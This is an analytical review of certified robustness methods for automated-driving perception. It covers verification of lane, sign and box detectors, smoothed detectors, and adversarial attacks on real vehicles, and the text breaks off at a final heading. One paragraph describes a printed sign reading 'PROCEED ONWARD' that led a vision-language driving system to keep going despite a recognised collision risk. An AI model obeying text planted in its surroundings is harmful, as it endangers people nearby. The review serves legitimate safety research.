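Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, trained networks to find the centre of the car's own lane at a fixed height in the image. The images came from TuSimple, a public dataset of highway scenes. Cheng cropped the sky out of each 1280 by 720 pixel frame, then shrank the rest to a 320 by 128 greyscale image.

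The training loss allows a tolerance around the label because labels are imprecise. In a quick trial, labelling the same image twice often gave answers about 10 pixels apart. Suppose the labelled position is 300 and the tolerance is 10, so the tolerated range is 290 to 310. If the network's output could lie anywhere from 285 to 312, the lower limit is 5 pixels outside the range and the upper limit is 2 pixels outside it. The loss is the square of their average, 3.5. It is zero once the whole interval is within the tolerated range.

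Cheng changed the values entering a late layer of the network, rather than the pixels, by up to 0.01 each. The intervals then pass through only the last few layers, so they grow less. But nobody knows which changes to the camera image the proof covers, because a small change to the pixels could move those values by more than 0.01.

Cheng trained 20 ordinary networks, then trained the best six for ten more passes through the data with the robust loss. Their average performance was "similar" to before, but the paper gives no figures, and the extra training could have hidden a small loss of accuracy. Under a simple one-step attack, some of the six became much harder to mislead and others barely changed. The paper doesn't report what share of test images the method could certify.

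### Traffic signs

Nobody seems to have published how much accuracy certified training loses on traffic signs. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 verification contest, which includes three traffic-sign networks, but they don't mention certified training in their description. The networks use mostly binary weights, which save memory and energy. They classify German signs with 96.5% accuracy on images of 64 by 64 pixels, 95.3% at 48 by 48 and 81.5% at 30 by 30.

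The contest tests each network on only three randomly chosen images, each at five radii from 1 to 15, and three images are far too few to estimate certified accuracy. Its figures do show that an ordinary change of country can lower accuracy. The network with 96.5% accuracy on German signs drops to 88.2% on Belgian signs and 81.5% on Chinese signs, even though the test includes only classes that also exist in the German set.

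Certified training may reduce accuracy less on traffic signs than on pedestrians, because signs have standard shapes and strong contrast. Signs resemble handwritten digits in this respect, and the loss on digits was small even at a large radius.

### Certifying a bounding box

Detectors are harder to certify than classifiers or steering networks. As *LipSSD* (2026) explains, a detector produces a variable number of boxes, each with scores and coordinates, and later steps discard some of them. One of those steps, non-maximum suppression, removes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring box. *LipSSD* limits how sharply a detector's output can change and tests the detector under attack, but does not provide certificates.

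In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) studied a simpler case, a network that draws one box around an airport runway. They scored the box by its intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match, and the proof had to show an IoU of at least 0.5 for every permitted change to the image.

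A verifier first finds the range of each box coordinate. Suppose the true box is 10 pixels wide and 10 high, and each edge of the predicted box could be up to 1 pixel too far in or out. Plain interval arithmetic combines the smallest possible shared area, 64, with the largest possible predicted area, 144. The lower limit on the IoU is then

$$\frac{64}{100+144-64} \approx 0.36,$$

and the certificate fails. But no box can have both areas. The shared area is 64 only if every edge is 1 pixel too far in, and then the predicted area is also 64.

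Cohen and colleagues avoid this error by using the fact that IoU never falls as a predicted edge moves towards the true edge. The worst box must therefore have each edge at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 combinations to check. In this example the lowest IoU is 0.64, so the certificate succeeds.

The test used 40 synthetic aerial images of one airport, resized to 256 by 256 pixels. With the tight CROWN bounds, the verifier certified 97.2% of boxes at a noise radius of 0.0004, 75% at 0.0006 and 27.8% at 0.0008. With plain IBP, it certified none. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the largest of these radii is about a tenth of 2/255.

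The network had no certified training, so these results don't measure how much such training reduces accuracy. They show that a small detector can lose most of its certificates at a radius far below those used in image benchmarks. The method is fast enough to use during training, and Cohen and colleagues call certified training for object detection an open question.

In a sequence of images from one landing approach, the worst-case box was least reliable when the aircraft was far from the runway. A similar pattern would follow from the earlier argument about distant pedestrians, though the cause may be different.

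A second network in the landing system uses the detected box to find the corners of the runway. Another group had verified a network for this step, but only up to a noise radius of $10^{-8}$, compared with $2\times10^{-4}$ for the box detector. Simply combining the two results guarantees the complete system only at the smaller radius. A vehicle that passes camera data through several networks would have the same problem.

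### Smoothed detectors and sensor fusion

Randomized smoothing can handle much larger detectors because it doesn't require bounds on the values inside the network. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to detectors by treating detection as the prediction of numbers, such as the position of a box edge. The method runs the detector on many noisy copies of the image and returns the median of each number.

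The median is useful because a small change to the image can move it only a limited distance through the original results. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the change has Euclidean length $\delta$, the new median lies between the percentiles

$$\Phi(-\delta/\sigma) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi(\delta/\sigma)$$

of the results on the original image, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. For a change half as long as $\sigma$, these are roughly the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the right edge of a box is at pixel 210 at the lower percentile and 216 at the upper one, no permitted change can move the median edge outside that range. An average has no such protection, because a few extreme results can move it a long way.

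Chiang and colleagues present this as a defence that works with any detector and needs no retraining. But a detector that was not trained on noisy images may miss many objects in them, much as the smoothed classifiers of Mohapatra and colleagues failed on most classes when trained without noise.

*COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) reports the test closest to real driving. It applied median smoothing to detectors that use a camera, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) or both. The detectors had to find the car in front in CARLA, a driving simulator, while that car turned by up to 30° or its distance varied between 10 and 15 metres. Each test used 62 scenarios and camera images of 64 by 87 pixels.

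Before smoothing, all five detectors found the car in every scenario with a confidence above 0.8 when its position was unaltered. The next table gives results for rotations of up to 20°. A detection counts only if confidence stays above 0.8 at every tested angle, and a box counts as certified if its IoU with the true box is provably above 0.5 throughout.

| Detector | Sensors | Detected, original | Detected, smoothed | Detection certified | Box certified |
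|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 58.1% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 19.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| CLOCs | Both | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 69.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | Both | 90.3% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The original CLOCs detector kept its confidence above 0.8 at every tested angle in all 62 scenarios, but the version smoothed to provide a guarantee did so in only 31. A car ahead can turn by 20° without any attacker, so these failures can happen in ordinary traffic. A lower confidence threshold might prevent some of them. But smoothing improved detection for MonoCon and MVX-Net.

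None of the detectors had strong guarantees for both detection and box position. In Huang and colleagues' results at 30°, FocalsConv had certified detection in all scenarios but no certified boxes, while CLOCs had certified boxes in 53.2% of scenarios and certified detection in only half. At least one of their figures must be wrong, because a guaranteed minimum can't be higher than a measured result. At 30°, MVX-Net has a certified detection rate of 99.7%, but it detected the car in only 93.6% of scenarios under the rotations they tested.

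The study doesn't separately report how the smoothed detectors scored on unaltered scenes, so it doesn't isolate the loss of clean accuracy. The simulated scenes were also very easy. MonoCon scored 100% on the simulated test data but only 19% on the moderate car test in KITTI, a benchmark of real street scenes. Some scenes contained pedestrians, but only as background.

The method also requires a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues split the 60° range into 600 intervals and used 1,000 noisy samples for each, or 600,000 samples per scenario. They would do this before deployment, but a car on the road would still need several noisy copies of every frame.

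Yin and colleagues write in the abstract of their review of certified defences for automated driving that smoothing can scale to large datasets with a loss of clean accuracy within 12%. The abstract doesn't give the dataset, noise level or perturbation radius for that figure. It can't be a general limit, because in the ImageNet results of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, clean accuracy fell by 23 points from the smaller radius to the larger one, not counting any accuracy already lost to smoothing at the smaller radius.

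### The gap in scale

The 2026 contest includes a very small object detector, a reduced version of the 2016 detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller main network and images of 52 by 52 pixels. It was trained with adversarial training rather than certified training. The verifier has to prove that at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence, and it checks the network's raw output without non-maximum suppression.

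The next table compares the images in these studies with one frame from the TuSimple highway data.

| Task | Source | Image size | Values per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Ladner and colleagues | 52 × 52, colour | 8,112 |
| Car detection, camera part | Huang and colleagues | 64 × 87, colour | 16,704 |
| Steering angle | Yang and colleagues | 66 × 200, colour | 39,600 |
| Lane position | Cheng | 320 × 128, grey | 40,960 |
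| Runway detection | Cohen and colleagues | 256 × 256, colour | 196,608 |
| Original highway frame | TuSimple data | 1280 × 720, colour | 2,764,800 |

The highway frame has about 340 times as many values as an image in the contest's detection task. Newer vehicle cameras can produce far larger images, with about 24 million values in an 8-megapixel colour image. Shrinking the image reduces the problem but removes detail. A pedestrian 40 pixels tall in a frame 1280 pixels wide is less than 2 pixels tall when the frame is shrunk to 52 pixels wide.

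Larger images lead to looser interval bounds because they need deeper networks. A nearby pedestrian covers more pixels in a sharper image, so the network needs more layers before one unit can combine information from head to foot. Mao and colleagues found that extra layers compound the looseness of IBP. Image size alone doesn't loosen the bounds, because each unit in an early layer depends on only a small patch.

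If each layer makes the intervals 10% wider than necessary, they will be about twice as wide as necessary after 7 layers and about 117 times as wide after 50. To match the 7-layer network, the 50-layer one would have to keep the excess to about 1.3% per layer. Certified training can reduce the excess, but only by suppressing more of the useful cancellation. We should therefore expect a deep detector to lose more accuracy than the seven-layer classifiers in the benchmarks, unless a better bounding method avoids the problem.

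The number of outputs also grows. The contest's detector predicts 5 boxes in each of 169 grid cells, or 845 boxes. With the same grid spacing, a frame of 1280 by 720 pixels would have 288,000. Proving that one pedestrian remains detected may require bounds on only a few boxes, but proving that an empty road produces no false alarm requires bounds on all of them.

Verifiers can load much larger networks than these. The contest includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters and another network with about 1.2 million input values, though the second has only six tasks and a combined time limit of six hours. The permitted changes can also be extremely small, such as a camera movement of about a hundredth of a millimetre in a benchmark for indoor robots.

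### The missing pedestrian experiment

There appears to be no published measurement of pedestrian recall for a detector trained with IBP or any other deterministic certified method, though the search was limited and may have missed an obscure result. Recent papers are consistent with this. For example, *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) says that existing verification of learned object detectors covers only local robustness, meaning robustness to small changes around individual images.

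The experiment would train several versions of one detector design, small enough for certified training, on the same street images. One version would use standard training, one would use adversarial training, and at least two would use certified training, at radii such as 1/255 and 2/255. The standard version should also use dropout or a similar remedy for overfitting, since that changed the conclusion for the steering network. Each version would get the same amount of computation, including tuning.

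A fair comparison also has to account for pretraining. Detectors used in practice often start from a network already trained on a large collection of images, and certified training may erase much of that advantage. Researchers could first train every version from scratch to isolate the effect of the training method. They could then compare the best certified detector with the best standard detector that runs on the same hardware, which is the choice a carmaker faces.

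The main result would be a full precision–recall curve for each version, with separate curves for pedestrians, cyclists and other classes. Pedestrians should also have separate curves for each distance range and each level of occlusion. The researchers would have to choose the thresholds on separate validation images and compare recall at the same number of false alarms.

They would also report certified recall. For $N$ labelled pedestrians, a threshold $\tau$ and a radius $\epsilon$, it could be

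$$R_{\text{cert}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf 1\big[\text{a verifier proves that pedestrian } j \text{ stays detected for every } x' \in C_\epsilon(x_j)\big],$$

where $x_j$ is the image containing pedestrian $j$. "Detected" means that the final output contains a pedestrian box with a score of at least $\tau$ and an IoU of at least 0.5. The proof has to include non-maximum suppression. Otherwise, a correct box could pass the check and then disappear because it overlaps a higher-scoring box around the next person.

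The test set would need to be large. Suppose the standard detector misses 10% of pedestrians and the certified one misses 12%. Measuring that difference to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, would require about 7,500 pedestrians for each detector if the two detectors' errors were independent. Testing both detectors on the same people would probably reduce the number needed. But a hundred consecutive frames of one person provide much less information than frames of a hundred different people, so the study should count encounters as well as bounding boxes.

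A smaller version looks feasible now. Researchers could retrain the contest's reduced YOLO detector with one of the current mixed losses, use the IoU bound from Cohen and colleagues, and test the detector on cropped images of pedestrians. The detector would still be far from a production one, but the experiment would give the first direct comparison of recall with and without certified training.

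## What the guarantee covers and what it is worth

A certificate is a proof about one image. If $c(x)$ is the class with the highest score on image $x$, the certificate establishes that

$$c(x') = c(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \in C_\epsilon(x).$$

The formula includes neither the correct label nor any other photograph. The next frame from the same camera usually falls outside the set of images the guarantee covers. If the car's movement shifts the edge of a white shirt by one pixel, values along that edge can change by 100 brightness steps, but a radius of 8/255 allows only 8.

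Certified accuracy summarizes many such proofs. If a verifier certifies correct answers on 64% of 10,000 test images, another image from the same source has about a 64% chance of the same result, give or take one percentage point. An image of a street in another city, in different weather, does not come from that source, so the proofs provide no estimate for it.

A car could also certify frames while driving, because the formula doesn't use the label. Interval bounds are fast enough for this, since they take about as much computation as running the network twice. But the most accurate certified networks at 2/255 rely on slower branch-and-bound verifiers. De Palma estimated that these take 11 seconds per image, during which a camera would record 330 frames.

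### Certificates for wrong answers

If a camera records a person in dark clothing and the network confidently answers "no pedestrian", a verifier may well certify that answer. The network then provably misses the person in every image the certificate covers. Discarding all certificates for "no pedestrian" would not help, because engineers want that answer certified when the road is empty.

Certified accuracy leaves out wrong answers that are certified as robust, and researchers rarely report how common these are. De Palma's best network at 2/255 misclassifies about 18% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so certified wrong answers could make up between 0% and about 18% of the test set.

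Cullen and colleagues prove that a certificate does not reveal whether someone has already tampered with the image. If an attacker changed each pixel value by at most 2 steps, and the altered image has a certificate at 2/255, the original image lies inside the certified set. The network must then give both images the same answer, so the attack has failed. But an attacker who changes values by 6 steps can push the image far enough into the "empty road" region that it also receives a certificate at 2/255. The car has only the altered image, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

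Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a certificate system currently offers. A car could slow down or consult another sensor whenever certification fails. With De Palma's network, however, these warnings would be hard to act on because certification would fail on 17% to 36% of ordinary images, depending on how many wrong answers have certificates.

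### Which hazards fit inside the radius

The table sorts the hazards of driving perception by whether a radius of 2/255 or 8/255 covers them.

| Hazard | Effect on the image | Inside the radius? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the camera feed | Whatever the attacker chooses | Only if the attacker stays within it |
| Sensor noise | Small random change to every value | In good light, at the larger radius |
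| Compression | Small changes, larger near sharp edges | Light compression only |
| Fog | Every value moves towards grey | Only very thin haze |
| Glare | Part of the image turns white | No |
| Occlusion | Another object replaces part of the person | No |
| Unfamiliar object | The whole scene is new | No |
| Printed patch or sign | Large change to a small area | No |

An attacker who controls the camera feed has little reason to stay within the guarantee's limit, even though digital tampering looks like the threat that the guarantee fits best. Keeping changes small matters when a person might inspect the image, but nobody inspects the frames inside a moving car, so the attacker could replay footage of an empty road instead.

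The certificate covers only weak noise, because it requires every pixel value to stay within the radius, and a colour frame of 1280 by 720 pixels has about 2.8 million values. If the noise is normally distributed, its standard deviation must be less than about a sixth of the radius for all the values to be nearly certain to stay within it. With intensity steps of 1/255, that is 1.3 steps for a radius of 8/255 and a third of a step for 2/255. Stronger noise takes the image outside the certified set, but it usually does little harm because its effects on the network mostly cancel.

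Fog mixes the light from an object with the brightness of the fog itself. If a fraction $t$ of the object's light gets through, a value $x$ becomes

$$x' = t\,x + (1-t)\,A,$$

where $A$ is the brightness of the fog. Take a dark coat with a value of 40 and fog with a value of 200. When 80% of the light gets through, the coat's value rises to 72, four times the change that 8/255 allows. The certificate covers this coat only if at least 95% of the light gets through, or almost 99% at 2/255.

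Some everyday hazards fall outside the certified radius. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, tested braking systems at night and with pedestrians in high-visibility clothing, both of which can change an image too much for the guarantee to apply. There seems to be no published estimate of how often fog, glare, occlusion or compression makes a network miss a pedestrian, so nobody can rank these hazards by frequency. None of the studies cited here reports a crash caused by small digital changes to a camera image.

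### Attacks on real vehicles

Researchers have occasionally fooled commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the broadest test since then in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at a security conference in 2025. There appears to be no comparable test of commercial vehicles from 2026.

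Wang and colleagues tested whether printed stickers could hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four recent cars made by leading brands. They did not have access to the cars' networks, so they designed the stickers against two publicly available detectors and hoped they would also work on the cars. Three attack methods, two detectors and five sign-recognition functions across the four cars gave 30 combinations. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park.

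Of the 30 attack combinations, two worked every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested the attacks on research models. However, each combination was run only three times, and an attack that succeeds half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of failing all three runs.

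Wang and colleagues attribute part of the low success rate to memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed every time the car could detect it. With ten independent chances to detect the sign and a 90% success rate at each, the attack hides the sign 35% of the time. Memory makes it easier to fake a sign, because one false detection is enough.

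Their own results suggest that memory is not the main reason, since the car that resisted every attack lacked this memory and the car that failed had it. Memory would also help less with pedestrians than with signs, because a stop sign stays where the car last detected it, while a pedestrian who disappears from view for a minute could be somewhere else.

Attacks on pedestrian detection have worked on research systems. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a person stood in the road with an A4 sheet on their chest while a car with a phone camera approached from 20 metres at about 7 km/h. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but failed completely when it had an adversarial pattern printed on it. The approach takes about ten seconds at that speed, so a tracker's short memory would not have made up for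 the missed detections.

Newer systems that combine vision with a language model have their own weaknesses. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Infrastructure Attacks on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, report a drop of 71.1 percentage points in pedestrian detection. The Decoder describes an attack that uses a printed sign instead of a hidden pattern. A small robot vehicle recognised an obstacle and the risk of a collision, but carried on because the sign read "PROCEED ONWARD". Such attacks succeeded in more than 87% of the physical tests.

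An attack that fools a perception network does not always change how the vehicle drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that caused over 70% misdetection without affecting the complete driving system, but also road-surface patches that pushed a lane-centring system out of its lane before a driver could react. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested complete driving systems in simulation and found that attacks making a vehicle stop for no reason often worked across different systems, while attacks with other goals required more tailoring to each one.

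All the physical attacks described here use visible objects, and a printed patch or sign can change the pixels it covers by far more than 8 steps. A certificate at 8/255 would not have ruled out any of them. It rules out only small digital changes, for which there is the least evidence of danger on the road.

### The case for proof

Supporters of certification can accept all of this and still argue that tests under attack are an unsafe basis for trust, because an attack can miss failures. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) reproduced an example called catastrophic overfitting. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a fast attack that changes every pixel once by the full radius. About halfway through training, the network's accuracy under a stronger, multi-step attack suddenly fell to almost zero, while its accuracy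 under the fast attack jumped. A team that tested only with the fast attack would have thought the network had improved.

Melis and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks often do worse against stronger or adaptive attacks. Mangal and colleagues point out that a valid certificate still holds when attacks improve.

A certificate applies to one exact set of weights, so a manufacturer that retrains the network for a software update has to verify the new version.

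Testing has also improved. AutoAttack, the standard combination of strong attacks, immediately exposes catastrophic overfitting. De Palma and colleagues write that good results against such attacks are generally considered sufficient for many practical uses. They make an exception for safety-critical systems, which include cars, because an unknown attack might still succeed.

### Do certified networks cope better with corrupted images?

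The guarantee's narrow scope would matter less if certified training also helped with noise, blur or bad weather. The best evidence comes from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), which took networks trained on handwritten digits and tested them on the same data with 15 kinds of corruption absent from training. Certified networks generally kept more of their accuracy than networks with standard training. They did especially well on images reduced to outlines, while adversarially trained networks did better on images with an added stripe.

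Certified and adversarial training both failed on brightness, a serious exception for a car, which has to cope with low sun, tunnels and headlights. Mao and colleagues name brightness as the only case where certified training did not improve on standard training, but they also write that certified training significantly worsens results on some corruptions. The benefit is therefore less consistent than their summary suggests.

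Their measure also favours inaccurate networks. It divides accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones, so a network with low clean accuracy can look resilient. The effect is small for digits, where every network is almost perfect on clean images, but large for photographs. In CTBench, standard training reaches 91.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the best certified network at 8/255 reaches 54.3%. Even if corruption didn't lower the certified network's accuracy at all, the standard network would still classify more corrupted images correctly unless it lost over 40% of its accuracy. At 2/255, where the best certified network reaches 78.8%, the standard network would have to lose about 14%.

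Mao and colleagues report consistent results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but a carmaker would need the absolute accuracies to judge them. On digits, how well a network handled corruption was only weakly related to its training radius or certified accuracy. Any benefit therefore seems to be a side effect of training for robustness, and an engineer could not infer it from the certificates.

### More robust, or only better understood?

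Certified networks are usually less accurate than adversarially trained networks with the same architecture, both on unaltered images and in tests against the small changes that certified training targets. De Palma's comparison of teachers and students showed this, and CTBench confirms it with separately tuned networks. EDAC in the table is a stronger form of adversarial training. For each setting, the table lists the certified method with the highest accuracy under attack.

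| Images and radius | Training | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | EDAC | 89.2% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | EDAC | 79.0% | 42.5% | about 0% |
| | SABR | 52.7% | 36.1% | 35.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | EDAC | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 36.0% | 28.5% | 27.7% |

The EDAC networks have zeros because the verifier ran out of time on each of the first ten images, after 1,000 seconds per image, and Mao and colleagues stopped there. The zeros don't show that the networks are fragile.

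Certified training sometimes beats ordinary adversarial training under attack when the radius is large. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SABR classifies 36.1% of images correctly under attack, compared with 35.9% for adversarial training, a difference of 18 images out of 10,000. SABR's clean accuracy is 26 points lower, and EDAC beats both methods.

On these figures, the main benefit of certified training is knowing how robust a network is, and the network itself may be less robust. Whether it is depends on how many failures the attacks miss. At 2/255, the true worst-case accuracy of the MTL-IBP network is between 64.4% and 67.7%. The EDAC network is more robust if the attacks overstate its accuracy by less than 4.7 points, and less robust if they overstate it by more than 8. At 8/255, EDAC's lead over SABR disappears if the attacks overstate EDAC's accuracy by more than about 7 points.

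On some certified networks, accuracy under attack is very close to true robust accuracy. For pure IBP at 2/255, accuracy under attack is 56.1% and certified accuracy is 56.0%, so the attacks missed very few of the images that can be made to fail. But certified networks are easier to attack thoroughly, because small changes to an image switch fewer of their ReLU units on or off. This makes the loss smoother and its worst point easier to find. On digits at a radius of 0.1, Mao and colleagues found about a third as much switching with IBP as with EDAC. Attacks could therefore miss more on the EDAC network, though nobody knows how much more.

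The choice depends partly on whether an engineer must assume the worst about robustness that has not been proved. If so, they have to treat the EDAC network as having almost none, and will choose the certified network. An engineer who goes by the most likely value will probably choose EDAC, because five to eight points would be a large error for a strong modern attack. EDAC also has 10 more points of clean accuracy at 2/255 and 26 more at 8/255.

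Certified training might do better under attack if researchers tuned it for that purpose. De Palma and colleagues did this and measured the results with AutoAttack. The table compares pure IBP with adversarial training with a ten-step attack. The results are averages over five runs on the same seven-layer design.

| Images and radius | Pure IBP, attacked | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.4% | 40.1% |
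| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 16.7% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 24/255 | 3.8% | 6.2% |

On CIFAR-10, IBP clearly beats adversarial training only at 24/255, and the difference at 16/255 is within the margin of error. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, adversarial training is ahead even at 24/255. Neither CIFAR-10 result is much use for driving, because the dataset has ten equally common classes and a network that assigned every image to the same class would have 10% certified accuracy at any radius.

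A small dose of interval bounds looks more useful. De Palma and colleagues also tested Exp-IBP, which multiplies the loss under attack by the interval ceiling instead of adding them:

$$L_{\text{Exp}} = L(f(x_{\text{adv}}),y)^{\,1-\alpha}\;\bar L_\epsilon(x,y)^{\,\alpha}.$$

Multiplication helps with deep networks, whose interval bounds can be enormous. At the start of training, the ceiling was more than $10^{10}$ times higher in the deeper design tested than in the shallower ones. With α at 0.1, raising the ceiling from 1 to $10^{10}$ multiplies the Exp-IBP loss by only 10, whereas a weighted sum would grow to about a billion.

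Exp-IBP prevented catastrophic overfitting in that deeper network. On the seven-layer design, it beat five-step adversarial training under attack at all three CIFAR-10 radii. But at 8/255, the version with the best accuracy under attack had no certificates from interval bounds. The best settings for robustness at that radius were different from the best settings for making the network easy to certify.

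Cullen and colleagues add that certificates could make a system less secure if attackers can see them. An attacker who knows that a frame is certified at 2/255 can start with changes larger than that. Cullen and colleagues recommend giving only trusted users access to certificates, but anyone who extracts the network from a car they own could compute them.

They also warn of "security theater", in which a manufacturer relies on the word "certified" and neglects other protections. Supporters can fairly answer that the fault lies in how people describe the proof, which remains valid. A manufacturer can reduce the risk by publishing the permitted changes alongside the certified accuracy, so that people don't mistake a proof about changes of 2/255 for protection against a printed patch.

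## When the guarantee outweighs the extra misses

A certified network is the safer choice if it prevents more failures under small worst-case changes than it adds in ordinary driving. Whether it does depends on how often such changes occur, and simple arithmetic gives the break-even frequency.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a carmaker has to choose between a certified network and an uncertified alternative. Let $q$ be the share of encounters in which the camera image contains a worst-case perturbation from inside the certified set. Let $D$ be the certified network's extra error on unaltered images, and $G$ its reduction in error under those perturbations. Choosing the certified network changes the overall failure rate by

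$$\Delta = (1-q)\,D - q\,G.$$

The certified network is safer when $\Delta$ is negative. If $D$ and $G$ are both positive, that happens when

$$q > \frac{D}{D+G}.$$

If $D$ is 2 points and $G$ is 18, for example, more than one encounter in ten must contain such a perturbation for the certified network to be safer. If $D$ is positive and $G$ is zero or negative, the certified network is never safer, because it makes more errors on unperturbed inputs and no fewer under attack.

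The rule treats fog, printed patches and every other hazard outside the certified set as ordinary driving, with the same gap $D$ between the two networks. This is a simplification, because the gap on those hazards could be larger or smaller.

### The rule applied to image benchmarks

The values for $D$ and $G$ come from the teacher and student networks that De Palma compared on image benchmarks. These networks classify small photographs, so the results only illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for a car.

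At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the student misclassifies 6.68 percentage points more of the unaltered images than its adversarially trained teacher, and 2.55 points more of the images under attack. When robustness is measured by attacks, $G$ is therefore −2.55, and the student does worse than the teacher at every value of $q$.

Attacks can miss failures, so the opposite extreme counts every image without a certificate as a failure. The teacher then fails on 98.8% of images and the student on 35.6%, which makes $G$ 63.2 points. The break-even $q$ is 6.68/(6.68 + 63.2), or about 9.6%.

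The table repeats the calculation for all four pairs. The last column uses the pessimistic value of $G$ beside it.

| Benchmark | $D$ | $G$, judged by attacks | $G$, if unproved means failed | Break-even $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.68 | −2.55 | 63.2 | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 23.03 | −4.82 | 35.8 | 39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 3.40 | −1.87 | 15.2 | 18% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 12.13 | −7.47 | 5.6 | 68% |

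The clean and attacked figures come from the full test sets, but the certified figures come from the first 500 images only. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student's certified accuracy has a sampling error of about 4 points either way, which moves the break-even $q$ only between 9.0% and 10.2%. The effect is much larger on ImageNet64, because those 500 images are unusually hard. Using the student's certified accuracy on all the test images, while still setting the teacher's to zero, lowers the break-even $q$ from 68% to about 46%.

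Counting every unproved image as a failure surely understates the teacher's worst-case accuracy. If the student's worst-case accuracy at 2/255 were its certified 64.4%, the break-even $q$ would be 21% for a teacher with a true worst-case accuracy of 40% at that radius, and 60% for a teacher with one of 60%.

$G$ is much less doubtful when the comparison is with a network that had only standard training. The standard CIFAR-10 network of Gowal and colleagues got no images right under attack at 8/255, while their IBP network was certified on 32%. But the clean accuracy gap was 34 points, so the break-even $q$ is still just over one half. A carmaker would also have to justify choosing certified training over adversarial training, which provides much of the same measured protection and loses less clean accuracy.

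### Why ordinary noise hardly adds to q

Random camera noise almost never resembles a worst-case perturbation. Suppose changing any one of $d$ pixel values by $\epsilon$ changes the score for "pedestrian" by $g\epsilon$. An attacker who moves every value in the harmful direction lowers the score by $dg\epsilon$. If random noise instead moves each value up or down by $\epsilon$ independently and with equal probability, the standard deviation of the change in score is only $\sqrt d\,g\epsilon$.

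The attack is therefore $\sqrt d$ times as strong as typical noise of the same size. That factor is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 1,660 for a highway frame of 1280 by 720 pixels. On CIFAR-10, noise does at least a tenth of the attack's damage only if it lands 5.5 standard deviations or more in the harmful direction, which happens in fewer than one image in 50 million.

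Real networks depend more on some pixels than on others, which narrows the gap between an attack and random noise. If only 100 values mattered, the attack would be 10 times as strong as the noise. Compression and flickering lights also produce patterned changes, which cancel out less than random ones do.

Large noise can still make a detector fail. *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025) shows a street scene in which a state-of-the-art detector misses the pedestrian directly in front of the car once the image contains salt-and-pepper noise. But that noise turns scattered pixels black or white, so it is far outside a radius of 8/255 and doesn't count towards $q$. Without a deliberate attacker, $q$ is probably close to zero, and any positive $D$ then makes the certified network the worse choice.

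### From frames to encounters

So far, $D$ and $G$ describe single images, but a car usually has many chances to see the same person. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) allows a tester to ignore a single missed frame if it provably makes no difference to the driving task. The relevant measure is how often the detector misses someone for long enough to cause harm.

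Let $m$ be the chance of a miss in one frame, $n$ the number of frames in which a detection would still be in time, and $\rho$ the chance that one outcome persists through all of them. If the frames are otherwise independent, the chance of missing the whole encounter is

$$P(\text{miss}) = \rho m + (1-\rho)\,m^n.$$

With the invented values $\rho = 0.1$ and $n = 10$, the detector misses about 0.2% of encounters when $m$ is 2% and about 0.5% when $m$ is 5%. Almost all of these misses come from the first term, because even 5% to the tenth power is only about one in ten trillion. A camera that recorded 100 frames in the same time would therefore miss just as many encounters.

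A tracker's memory reduces the extra misses from 3 points per frame to 0.3 points per encounter, but the certified network still misses two and a half times as many people. If misses were equally likely to persist with and without an attack, $D$ and $G$ would shrink by the same factor and the break-even $q$ would stay the same.

### Evidence that misses come in runs

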